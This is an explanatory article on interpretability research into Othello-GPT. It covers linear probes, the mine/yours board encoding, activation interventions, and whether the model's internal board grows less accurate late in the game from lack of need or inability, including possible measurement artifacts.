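# Why Othello-GPT's internal board grows less accurate late in the game: no need to compute it, or no ability

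## What is Othello-GPT, and how do researchers read a board from it?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, trained only on lists of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network trained only to continue sequences also forms an internal representation of the process that produces them. Othello suits this test because a short program can compute the true board from the moves, so researchers can compare it, square by square, with the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a game).

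Research on this subject began with that paper and a 2023 follow-up. Both are old for this field, but researchers were still running new tests on the same kind of model in 2026.

### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and Black moves first. Four discs start in the centre. In the layout used here, Black's are on D4 and E5, and White's are on D5 and E4.

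A move in Othello has to outflank at least one opposing disc. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define outflanking as placing a disc so that a row of the opponent's discs has one of the mover's discs at each end. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and as short as one disc. Every outflanked disc then flips to the mover's colour.

Suppose Black opens at C5. White's disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. If White answers at C6, the disc on D5 lies diagonally between white discs on C6 and E4, so it turns white again. D5 has changed color twice in two moves, although neither player placed a disc there.

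A player who can outflank at least one disc must move, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 moves. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are empty. The colour of a disc is harder to work out because it depends on every flip since the square was filled.

### The model and its training

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, the unit of text that a language model reads, and represented a game as a sequence of up to 60 tokens. Nothing in this input describes the board, the geometry of the squares or the rules. They trained the network on 20 million synthetic games in which both sides picked legal moves at random. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads (the components that copy information from earlier moves to later ones), and works with vectors of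 512 numbers. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that it has 25.3 million parameters.

The players in the training games choose among legal moves at random, so the model can't predict which one comes next. The best it can do is spread its probability over the legal moves and give none to the rest. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying the legal moves, and rewards an accurate internal board only as far as it helps with that.

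In the original test, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on ordinary games was 0.02%. A version trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for validation, had an error rate of 5.17%. Below, "Othello-GPT" means the version trained on random games.

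*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-tested the released network and found that its top prediction was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. The rate fell to 98.67% immediately after a forfeited turn, which the input does not mark. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability the model puts on illegal moves. They found that it stays low but rises with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

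### The residual stream, the logit lens and probes

At each position in the move list, a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the move at that position. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map (the "unembedding") turns the vector into a score for each possible next move.

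Every layer adds to the same vector, so researchers can apply the final map after an earlier layer to see which moves the model would predict if it stopped there, a method called the logit lens. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used it on Othello-GPT. The top prediction was illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 7.9% after the fourth and 0.1% after the eighth. So the predictions become legal gradually, and for some positions they are settled well before the last layer.

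The logit lens shows moves, so to read the board, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the residual stream as input and outputs the contents of a square. Training the probe doesn't change the network. A linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers in the residual stream, one for each possible state of the square, and picks the state with the largest sum. Each set of weights is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, so a probe for the whole board consists of 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

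Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful enough probe could read the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. Researchers would then learn little about the network from the probe's accuracy. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

### Why "mine" and "yours" work where "black" and "white" fail

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to label each square black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, close to the 26.7% they got on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, got the error rate down to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

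Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, came across a simpler answer while looking at single neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to white on D1 with black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse colours on even-numbered moves. That makes little sense in terms of black and white. It makes sense if the neuron responds to whose disc it is, relative to the player about to move. The follow-up paper therefore trained linear probes on the labels mine, yours and empty, and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. These are the accuracies, in percent, at eight successive points in the residual stream:

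| Point | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Non-linear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe's best accuracy is 99.6%, compared with 75% with the old labels. It also does better than the non-linear probe did with the old labels.

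A little algebra explains the gap. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *s* × *t* is +1. Suppose the residual stream holds *s* and *t* as two directions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *as* + *bt* + *k*, and label the disc black when the sum is positive. The sums for the two black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*k*, so *k* has to be positive. The sums for the two white cases, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), also add up to 2*k*, so *k* can't be positive, and therefore no choice of weights labels all four cases correctly.

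This is the "exclusive or" problem, a standard example of a problem that a linear classifier cannot solve but a network with one hidden layer can. Nanda guesses that the non-linear probes of 2022 had learned to solve it. Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, so the linear black/white/empty probe can still identify empty squares. Averaged over a game, roughly half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 75%.

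The relative labels also suit the task. If every disc on the board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's, so a network that stores "mine" and "yours" can use the same computation for both players.

A predictor with no information about flips can reach about 80% accuracy. Garg fitted one using only whether each square had been played, by whom and how long ago. Garg's linear black/white/empty probe scored 74.5%, below that baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/yours/empty probe scored 98.6%, about nine tenths of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

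Others have found the same encoding. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear mine/yours/empty probes also work on transformers trained on variants of Othello with altered rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) again reports 99% accuracy on Othello-GPT, and shows that the 192 directions can be reproduced by multiplying together a smaller set of vectors for squares and for their contents.

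### What an intervention adds

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. The board could be a by-product of some other computation, present in the residual stream while later layers use other information.

To test whether the network uses its internal board to predict moves, researchers change that board and see whether the predictions change. For example, after Black opens at C5, White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. Researchers could then edit the activations so that the probe reads D5 as White's disc instead of Black's. On the altered board, C6 is no longer legal, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. If the network uses the internal board, its predictions should change to match, even though the input moves are the same.

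Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent, adjusting the activations step by step until the probe reported the new board. Nanda and colleagues needed only vector addition:

*x*′ = *x* + *α* × *p*

Here *x* is the residual stream, *p* is the probe's direction for the desired content of the square (say, "mine" for D5), and *α* sets the strength of the edit. They added the vector at every layer because otherwise information that earlier layers wrote before an edit can still reach the output.

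They tested this on 1,000 positions, changing one square in each. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the model's top *N* predictions and counted how many illegal moves were included and how many legal moves were left out. With no intervention, the model averaged 2.72 errors per position because its predictions still matched the old board. Vector addition reduced the average to 0.10, similar to the 0.12 achieved with gradient descent. Erasing a disc worked even better, reducing the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

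The 2022 experiments included a harder test, with target boards that no legal game can reach. The altered board in the example above is one of these, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. Errors on these unreachable boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have seen such boards in training, so a stored link between familiar positions and their legal moves would not produce this result. Lee and colleagues got errors near zero when changing several squares at once, but they searched over edit strengths for each test position, so their result is a best case.

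These results are strong evidence that the predictions depend on the internal board, but the predictions may also depend on something else. A network could combine the board with a shortcut, a computation that gives the right moves without the full board, and still respond to edits most of the time.

### World states and world models

The world state is the true state of the process that generates a sequence. In Othello, this is the contents of all 64 squares and whose turn it is. The internal board is the network's version of this state, as a probe reads it from the activations.

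"World model" is a looser term, but *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that fits the Othello work. A network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. To rule out trivial cases, the definition also requires that no equally simple function can find that state in the raw input or in the output. The world model is causal if the network's output depends on it, and causally complete if it determines the output entirely. The interventions above support the claim that Othello-GPT's world model is causal, but not that it is causally complete.

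The definition requires only that the network represent the current state, not that it simulate moves or use the board for anything beyond its training task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applies a stricter test. It fine-tunes Othello-trained models on small new tasks and checks whether they generalise according to the board. They mostly do not, even though their moves are almost always legal. The claim that Othello-GPT has a world model is therefore a fairly modest claim about legal-move prediction.

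Other networks also learn to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

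Their evidence about the board is weaker. They measured how well a linear map could align one model's activations with another's, rather than training probes, and found similarities between 69% and 97%. Two models can have similar activations without either containing an accurate board. The models in this comparison had also been trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage they still predicted illegal moves in roughly a quarter to a third or more of synthetic positions.

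Probes and interventions together led to the view that Othello-GPT first updates its internal board, then uses that board to work out the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives this as the standard account. If this account were complete, the network would need a correct board before it could get the legal moves right.

But in the second half of the game the internal board becomes less accurate, and the model often identifies the legal moves before the board is correct. Is the late board inaccurate because predicting legal moves doesn't require the whole board, or because the model can't compute the board and has learned another way to predict the moves?

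## What happens to the internal board in the second half of the game?

Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the internal board first becomes correct with the layer where the legal moves first become correct, at every stage of the game. From around move 30, the legal moves are often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and in a growing share of positions the board is not completely correct at any layer.

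### Which comes first, the board or the moves?

To find how early the model computes the full board, Nanda and colleagues applied a linear probe to the residual stream at each layer and recorded the earliest layer at which the probe labelled all 64 squares correctly.

They used the logit lens to time the moves. For a position with *N* legal moves, they took the *N* highest-scoring moves at each layer and recorded the earliest layer at which all of them were legal. At that layer, the top *N* moves are exactly the legal ones, so the test is much stricter than checking only the top prediction.

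For example, after Black opens at C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose the probe first gets the whole board right at layer 2. At layer 4 the three highest-scoring moves are C4, C6 and D6, and at layer 5 they are C4, C6 and E6. D6 is illegal, so the moves are first right at layer 5, three layers after the board. (These layer numbers are invented.)

Each position then falls into one of four groups, which the paper shows as coloured bars for each move number:

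| Outcome | Bar | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Board right at an earlier layer than the moves | Light grey | The expected order, which becomes less common late in the game |
| Board and moves right at the same layer | Dark grey | Sometimes, in the first few moves |
| Moves right at an earlier layer than the board | Black | From around move 30, and more often towards the end |
| Board never completely right | Red | More often towards the end |

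Two curves on the same chart show the average earliest layer for the board and for the moves.

The ties in the opening are likely due to memorisation. Both the board and the moves are right at the first layer, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the openings because there are few possible ones.

The black bars show the "moves before board" pattern, which the paper calls MOVEFIRST. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the standard account, in which the model computes the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The red bars are also a problem for that account. The model's top prediction is almost always legal, so in many of these positions it must be finding legal moves from a partly wrong board, or from something else.

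### Does the pattern depend on requiring a perfect board?

Getting all 64 squares right is a demanding standard. The best linear probe labels 99.6% of squares correctly on average. If its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right about 77% of the time (0.996^64). At 98% accuracy per square, that would fall to 27%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because one move can flip several discs, so real errors probably cluster. Still, a small drop in accuracy per square could produce many boards with errors, and the wrong squares might not affect which moves are legal.

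Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two looser criteria. One required only 90% of the board to be right, which allows up to six wrong squares. The other required only a "minimum set" of squares to be right, those that make each legal move playable.

The position after C5 shows how small this set can be. White can legally play C6, C4 or E6 because each is empty and has a black disc (on D5, D4 and E5 respectively) between it and the white disc on E4. These conditions involve only seven squares, so the board would still pass if the other 57 were all wrong.

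Under both criteria, late in the game, the model still often got the moves right before it got the board right. The 90% result suggests that the delay doesn't come from a few difficult squares that the model fills in last.

The minimum-set result is stronger evidence against the standard account, in which the model derives the legal moves from its board. Such a model would need at least the squares in the minimum set before it could derive the moves, and it would need many others to rule out illegal moves. Late in the game, the model often fails to compute even the minimum set in time. This result assumes that the probe reads the same board that the model uses, and the probe could be missing part of it.

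### How does the board's accuracy change from move to move?

Nanda and colleagues measured the accuracy of their probes at each move number and found that it drops towards the end of the game.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, found the same drop when it measured accuracy on only the occupied squares, for every layer and move number. At each layer, the internal board was very accurate up to some move and then became less accurate.

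Accuracy falls late in the game even when empty squares are excluded, so the model's record of disc colours must be getting worse, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. Excluding empty squares matters because they are easy to identify. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, a probe could tell empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy after only the attention part of the first layer. As the board fills up, there are fewer of these easy squares, which would lower the average accuracy even if the model tracked disc colours equally well throughout.

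*MetaOthello* reports a related result for a model trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost discs of an outflanked row flip. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. On the squares where the two boards differ, probes for the variant's board became steadily less accurate as the game went on.

The same model also kept an internal estimate of which game the moves came from. A move that is legal only in ordinary Othello should reduce the estimated probability of the variant to zero, but the estimate responded less fully to such moves in longer games.

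These declines resemble the one in Othello-GPT, but they may have a different cause. The mixed model has to track two possible boards at once, and the probe result covers only the squares where the boards differ.

### Do the model's predictions get worse too?

It matters whether Othello-GPT also makes more mistakes late in the game. If its predictions stayed equally good while the board got worse, the lost accuracy would not hurt the model's performance. If they also got worse, there would still be some training pressure to improve the late board.

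Cao and colleagues studied those mistakes by sorting illegal moves into three classes:

- **Occupied square (R1):** the move places a disc on a square that already has one.
- **No outflanking (R2):** the square is empty, but the move outflanks nothing.
- **Wrong turn (R3):** the move would be legal if it were the opponent's turn.

After C5, with White to move, D4 is illegal because it is occupied, and A1 is illegal because it outflanks nothing, though it is empty. E3 would be legal only for Black. Such a wrong-turn move also outflanks nothing for the player about to move, but Cao and colleagues count it separately.

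The model can avoid the first kind of mistake, playing on an occupied square, just by tracking which squares have been played. To avoid the other two kinds, it generally needs the disc colours as well. If wrong colours cause the late mistakes, most of those mistakes should be of the second and third kinds.

Cao and colleagues measured how often the model breaks the rules by having it generate 1,000 games, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. The rising curve mentioned earlier, which reaches 7.1% at move 58, comes from these games.

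This number is easy to misread. The caption describes it as the probability of an illegal move at a given move number, which would mean that the model puts 7.1% of its probability on illegal moves at move 58. But the appendix defines a cumulative probability:

*P*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigns to illegal moves at the first prediction, *p*₂ the probability at the second, and so on. *P*(*t*) is the chance of at least one illegal move by that point in the game, so it would rise even if the model were equally good at every move. A constant 0.13% per move, for example, would bring it to about 7% by move 58. The rise therefore doesn't show that late predictions are worse than early ones.

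Cao and colleagues counted the illegal moves in the generated games and found that 11.5% of games had at least one by move 59. This is higher than the 7.1% from the calculated curve, probably for two reasons. The curve excludes each game after its first illegal move, so the remaining games are those where the model did better. It also excludes positions where a player forfeits a turn, and Othello-GPT's top prediction is less reliable in those positions.

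These figures are compatible with the error rate of 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported. They checked only whether the model's top prediction was legal, one move at a time. Suppose a model always puts 99.8% of its probability on legal moves and spreads the remaining 0.2% thinly over illegal ones. Its top prediction would always be legal, so its error rate would be zero. But if it generated a game by sampling 58 moves, the chance of at least one illegal move would be about 11%.

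Better evidence that late predictions get worse comes from a smaller model. *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a replication on a 6-by-6 board, where a game has at most 32 moves. The model has 8 layers and about 6 million parameters, and trained on 2 million random games. Its author measured how often the top prediction was illegal at each move number:

- For the first 11 moves, it was always legal.
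- The error rate was highest at move 27, at 1.4%.
- At the final move, the prediction was again always legal.

This is a per-move measure, so it doesn't have the cumulative curve's problem. The training games included no forfeited turns, so forfeits can't explain the late errors.

The size of the peak is less certain. The post gives an overall error rate of 0.03%, but a 1.4% error rate at one move alone would bring the average over a 32-move game to about 0.04%. The two numbers may come from different samples.

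*othello gpt 0* suggests that the late errors likely occur because the internal board becomes less accurate as the game goes on. The final move is an exception because only one empty square is left, so the model can get it right without knowing any disc colours. This explanation is plausible, but *othello gpt 0* does not test whether the internal board was wrong in the same positions where the model predicted illegal moves. The errors could also come from the later step of turning a board into moves.

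If wrong boards do cause these errors, training would reward the model for making its late boards more accurate. That would be evidence against the idea that the model has no use at all for a better board, but weak evidence, because even at the move where it does worst, the smaller model's top prediction is legal more than 98% of the time.

### What could explain the less accurate board?

Nanda and colleagues gave two possible explanations and said it was unclear which was right. Both involve an alternative circuit, a group of network components that finds legal moves without the full board.

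- **No need:** the model "does not bother to compute the perfect board state", because alternative circuits still let it predict legal moves correctly.
- **Inability:** the model "struggles to compute the correct board state" late in the game, and so it learns another circuit instead.

The paper's appendix repeats both explanations, but is more cautious about the first, saying only that alternative circuits "might exist at end games".

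"Bother" and "struggle" are figures of speech, since a network doesn't decide how much effort to make. The no-need explanation is about the training objective. Training adjusts the network to predict moves, so if a shortcut already gives the right moves late in the game, training does little to make the network represent the remaining squares correctly. The inability explanation is about what the network can compute with its architecture, size and training. If it can't compute an accurate late board, training will favour any other method that produces legal moves.

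The explanations therefore disagree about cause and effect. In the no-need explanation, the model doesn't need an accurate board because it has a shortcut, while in the inability explanation it needs the shortcut because it lacks an accurate board. Both explanations predict that the moves appear before the board, so observing that order can't show which one is right.

Both explanations could also be partly true. The network might be able to compute an accurate board late in the game, but doing so might take up a large part of the network and improve its predictions only slightly. Training might then leave the board inaccurate, and the choice between calling that a lack of need or a lack of ability would be somewhat arbitrary.

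Nanda and colleagues also suggested how the shortcut might work. After 28 moves, half of the squares are filled, and as the game continues, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move. The model might therefore combine the fact that a square is empty with something simple about its surroundings, such as whether it lies on the border or has the player's own discs around it. They did not identify such a circuit in the network.

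Editing the internal board still changes the predicted moves late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues proposed that the model contains several circuits and uses the board alongside any shortcut.

They also suggested that the model refines its predictions layer by layer. In the late game, simple circuits in the early layers might make a first prediction of the legal moves, which later layers might then correct using the board. In many positions the first prediction would already be right, so the moves would appear before the board even though the model goes on to use the board.

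Several of their measurements fit this idea. Both the board and the predicted moves improve gradually over the layers, and the probes for different layers point in similar directions, as they should if each layer adjusts the same representation. The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Probes for this information improve from an F1 score of 74.8% at the first point they tested to 97.1% at the sixth. (F1 combines the share of flips that the probe finds with the share of its reported flips that are real.)

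Gradual refinement could explain why the model often gets the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, but not why the board is still wrong at the last layer in many late-game positions.

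## Could the drop come from the way it is measured?

Some of the drop probably comes from the way it is measured. Measured accuracy could fall late in the game even if the model tracked every disc as well as before, because late boards have fewer easy empty squares, a forfeited turn can put the wrong label on every disc, and a probe fitted to the whole game may read late positions badly. The finding that moves appear before the board has a further problem, because researchers time the board with one method and the moves with another.

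### Fewer empty squares

Empty squares are easy for a probe to identify. Wong, who trained the 6-by-6 model in *othello gpt 0*, found that a probe for them was already perfect after the first layer's attention. As discs replace empty squares, the average accuracy across the board falls.

An invented example shows the size of this effect. Suppose the probe never makes a mistake on an empty square, and mislabels each disc with a probability of 1% at every stage of the game, independently of the others. After move *t* the board holds *t* + 4 discs, so:

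mean error per square = 0.01 × (*t* + 4) / 64

chance that the whole board is right = 0.99^(*t* + 4)

| Move | Discs | Mean error per square | Whole board right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0.22% | 87% |
| 30 | 34 | 0.53% | 71% |
| 55 | 59 | 0.92% | 55% |

The error per square grows fourfold in this example, even though the model tracks discs equally well throughout. The 1% error rate per disc is realistic. A linear probe trained by Cao and colleagues labelled 99.4% of squares correctly, averaged over 58 positions per game. Just over half of the squares hold discs on average, so if all the mistakes were on discs, the probe mislabelled about 1.1% of them.

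A growing share of boards that are never completely right is therefore weak evidence that the model gets worse at tracking discs. With a constant error per disc, the error per square rises in a straight line and less than doubles between move 30 and move 59. A steeper rise in the published curves would mean that the probe was mislabelling individual discs more often. The error per disc can also be estimated from the share of perfect boards. If a fraction *q* of boards with *n* discs is completely right, the implied error per disc is 1 − *q*^(1/*n*). At move 55, a share of 30% would imply an error of 2% per disc, twice the rate in the example.

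It is simpler to leave out the empty squares. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* did this and still found a drop, so the shrinking number of empty squares can't be the whole explanation. But the post shows this drop only in a plot, without exact numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the original drop remains.

Even among occupied squares, some are easier than others. The disc the opponent has just placed is normally "yours", and the model can get its location from the latest token. This easy disc is one of 14 on the board at move 10 and one of 59 at move 55. If the probe always got it right and mislabelled 1% of the others, the error per disc would rise only from 0.93% to 0.98%, too little to matter.

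### Forfeited turns

To label discs as "mine" or "yours", researchers need to know whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues counted black discs as "mine" at odd timesteps and white discs as "mine" at even ones, a rule Lee and colleagues also describe. The rule works until a player forfeits a turn. The other player then moves twice in a row, and the labels are reversed from that point until another forfeit.

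Suppose the model handles the forfeit correctly and its internal board follows the real player to move. The probe would then read every disc correctly, but scoring against the odd/even labels would count every disc as wrong, which at move 55 means 59 of 64 squares. If this happened in only 1% of positions, average accuracy at that move would fall by 0.92 percentage points, as much as the entire error in the invented example. Baldwin (2024) notes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that forfeits occur particularly towards the end of the game. Wrong labels alone could therefore produce a late drop.

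Nanda and colleagues don't mention forfeited turns, so it is unclear whether their labels were right after one. The same uncertainty applies to the plot that leaves out empty squares. Accounts of the model's vocabulary also differ. Nanda and colleagues describe 60 tokens, one for each playable square, while Nanda and Baldwin describe 61, including one for a pass. The extra token does not guarantee that the games mark forfeits. In the games that Cao and colleagues used, it never appears, and the same colour moves twice in a row. Cao and colleagues therefore replayed each game to find out whose turn it was, and Baldwin also labelled discs according to the actual player.

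With corrected labels, Cao and colleagues' best layer reached an average accuracy of 99.48%, close to the 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues reported, so the labelling errors seem to have little effect on the average. Baldwin found that a linear probe could identify which colour moves next with over 99% accuracy, so the model usually keeps track of the turn.

The 99.48% average also limits how large a real drop could be. If all of that probe's mistakes fell in the last ten of the 58 positions, the boards at those positions would have only about two wrong squares each. But an average over the whole game can't show whether accuracy fell in those positions.

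Forfeits could also make the internal board itself less accurate. Some attention heads attend mainly to every second move, and those moves are normally all by the same player. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found that attention patterns hardly vary from game to game. After a forfeit, a head with a fixed alternating pattern would attend to the wrong player's moves from before the forfeit, and later layers would have to correct for it. The resulting drop in accuracy would be real, but it would have little to do with the late game itself.

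Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring accuracy late in games without forfeits. If the drop disappeared, forfeits would be the cause, and researchers could use labels made by replaying the games to tell whether the error was in the scoring or in the model. Wong's forfeit-free 6-by-6 games come close to this test, but Wong reports board accuracy only as an average over moves.

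Wrong labels can't easily explain the moves-before-board pattern. A position fits that pattern only if the probe gets the board right at some layer and the moves are right at an earlier one. Wrong labels make nearly every disc look wrong at every layer, so the position would count as one where the board is never right.

### A late encoding that the probe misses

If the model stored late boards along slightly different directions in the residual stream than earlier boards, a probe fitted to the whole game would make more mistakes on the late ones, even though the information was still there.

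This problem especially affects Nanda's first probe. Nanda fitted and scored it without the first and last five moves of each game, so its accuracy gives no information about the last five. Nanda excluded these moves because the model "seemed to do weirder things" there. Nanda's example is from the start of the game, where the residual stream vector at the first move is about 20 times as long as at any other move. Cao and colleagues also found an unusually long vector at the first move and left that position out.

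A probe fitted to all moves still has the problem, because it uses the directions that work best on average. It may also use correlations between squares that change as the board fills up. In one of Baldwin's interventions, changing the disc on A1 also changed B2 in the internal board. Baldwin could not tell whether the model mixed the two squares or the probe had learned to use one as a rough guide to the other. If the probe relies on such a correlation and the correlation weakens late in the game, the probe will become less accurate.

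Interventions provide some evidence that the directions do not change completely. When Nanda and colleagues used their ordinary probe directions to change one square in each of 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors in the predicted moves fell from 1.988 to 0.112. So the model still responds to these directions late in the game. But the test doesn't distinguish move 31 from move 59, and an edit can work even if its direction is only approximately right. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that Othello models use linear board information causally only in certain layers and at certain game lengths, so the role of these directions may depend on the stage of the game.

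A direct test would be to fit separate probes to early, middle and late positions, with the same amount of training data for each, and compare their accuracy on new late positions. If the late probe removed the drop, the information was in the model's activations and the general probe had missed it. Researchers could also keep the general probe's directions and refit only its constants, which set how large a weighted sum must be before the probe chooses "mine" over "yours". If this also removed the drop, the directions would be the same late in the game and only the baseline would have moved.

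If a linear probe for late-game positions were still inaccurate, we could use a non-linear probe to check whether the model had switched to a non-linear encoding. The result would be harder to interpret, because a non-linear probe might compute part of the board rather than read it from the model.

The tensor product probes of Lee and colleagues could show what kind of change had taken place. They give each square *s* a vector **r**ₛ, and each possible content *c* (mine, yours or empty) a vector **f**꜀. A linear map turns the residual stream *x* into a matrix **B**(*x*), and the probe computes

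score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B**(*x*) **f**꜀

for each square and content, then picks the content with the highest score. With 52 numbers in each square vector and 2 in each content vector, this takes 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for an ordinary linear probe. When Cao and colleagues trained both on the same positions, the tensor product probe was almost as accurate, at 99.2% against 99.4%.

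Each score is still a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so a tensor product probe can find only what a linear probe fitted to the same positions could also find. But researchers can refit its parts separately, for example by training it on the middle of the game and then refitting only the three content vectors, six numbers in all, on late positions. If accuracy recovered, the distinction between mine, yours and empty would have shifted in the same way for every square. If it recovered only with a new map **B**, the model's representation of the board would have changed more thoroughly.

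### Timing the board and the moves with different methods

The finding that legal moves appear before the board does relies on comparing the logit lens with a probe, and the two may not be equally sensitive. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer but applied the model's final output map unchanged to every layer. That map suits the last layer, and an earlier layer might contain the legal moves in a form that it can't decode. This difference should make the moves appear later relative to the board, which is the opposite of what they found.

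The scoring, however, favours the moves late in the game. Ranking every legal move above every illegal one becomes much easier as the board fills up. Suppose an early layer contains only which squares are empty, and the logit lens ranks those squares in random order:

- At move 10, with 50 empty squares and 10 legal moves, the chance of putting all the legal moves on top is less than one in ten billion.
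- At move 55, with 5 empty squares and 3 legal moves, it is one in ten.
- If all 5 empty squares are legal, success is certain.

In the second case, a layer can pass by luck, and each layer where the ranking changes is another chance for this to happen. The third case involves no luck, because the empty squares determine the legal moves, which is the premise of the no-need explanation.

Having more discs also delays the layer at which the board reaches the accuracy threshold. At the second point in the residual stream, the linear probe's average accuracy of 94.8% corresponds to an error of roughly 10% per disc. At that rate, a board with 14 discs would have one or two wrong squares, while a board with 59 would have about six, the most that the looser 90% test allows. At the third point, the fuller board would have only about three. So even under the looser test, a late board could reach the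 threshold about a layer later than an early one without any change in how well the model tracks discs. The delay would be longer if all 64 squares had to be right.

A fairer comparison would also use probes trained to detect legal moves at each layer, and would subtract the success rate expected from the empty squares alone. It could also require the moves to remain correct through all later layers, which would exclude many rankings that are correct by chance.

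More powerful probes would need a control task, in which researchers train the probe on made-up labels that there is no reason for the network to store, such as a random board for each combination of the last two moves. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the made-up ones. A probe that does well on both can memorise labels by itself, so its accuracy on the real board is weak evidence that the network stores the board.

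Making a probe too powerful raises its accuracy, so excess power can't explain why a linear probe gets worse. If a non-linear probe recovered the late board, control tasks would matter, and researchers would have to measure selectivity on late positions specifically.

Lee and colleagues built a different control that could be used to test the drop. They replaced the model's activations with artificial ones, giving every combination of square and content a random vector and adding up the 64 vectors for each board. Their probe was 99% accurate on these too. These artificial activations store late boards as completely as early ones, so if a probe's accuracy on them also fell late in the game, the fall would have to come from the probe and the changing boards.

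### Which part of the observation is safe?

The drop in disc accuracy and the moves-before-board pattern are open to different objections. The drop remains after researchers exclude empty squares, but wrong labels after forfeits or a change in how the model encodes the board late in the game could still explain some or all of it.

The finding that the model gets the moves right at an earlier layer than the board is the safer one. Forfeits would put positions in a category that doesn't produce this pattern, and the untrained logit lens makes it harder to detect. A shift in the encoding is also a less likely cause, because the probe reads the board correctly a few layers later in these positions. Lucky rankings and the larger number of discs probably make the pattern look more common than it is. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since it also appears when only the minimum set of squares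 has to be correct. The pattern's exact frequency is much less certain than its existence.

No one has yet checked the drop by measuring accuracy on occupied squares at each move, with labels from replayed games and a probe fitted to late positions. Until someone does, a wrong board in the probe's output doesn't prove that the model lacks the right one.

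## How much of the board does predicting legal moves require late in the game?

As a game of Othello nears its end, the legal moves depend on fewer and fewer discs. The no-need explanation is that training, which rewards the model only for predicting moves, therefore stops rewarding it for labelling every disc correctly. This explanation fits the last move perfectly, because no disc's colour matters then, but it fits less well around move 30, where the moves-before-board pattern begins, because the legal moves still depend on much of the board.

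### When do two boards count as the same?

Two boards are *next-move equivalent* if they allow the same legal moves. A "board" here includes whose turn it is, so each square is mine, yours or empty. In the training games every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction is the same for both boards. If only the next move mattered, a perfect predictor could ignore every difference between them.

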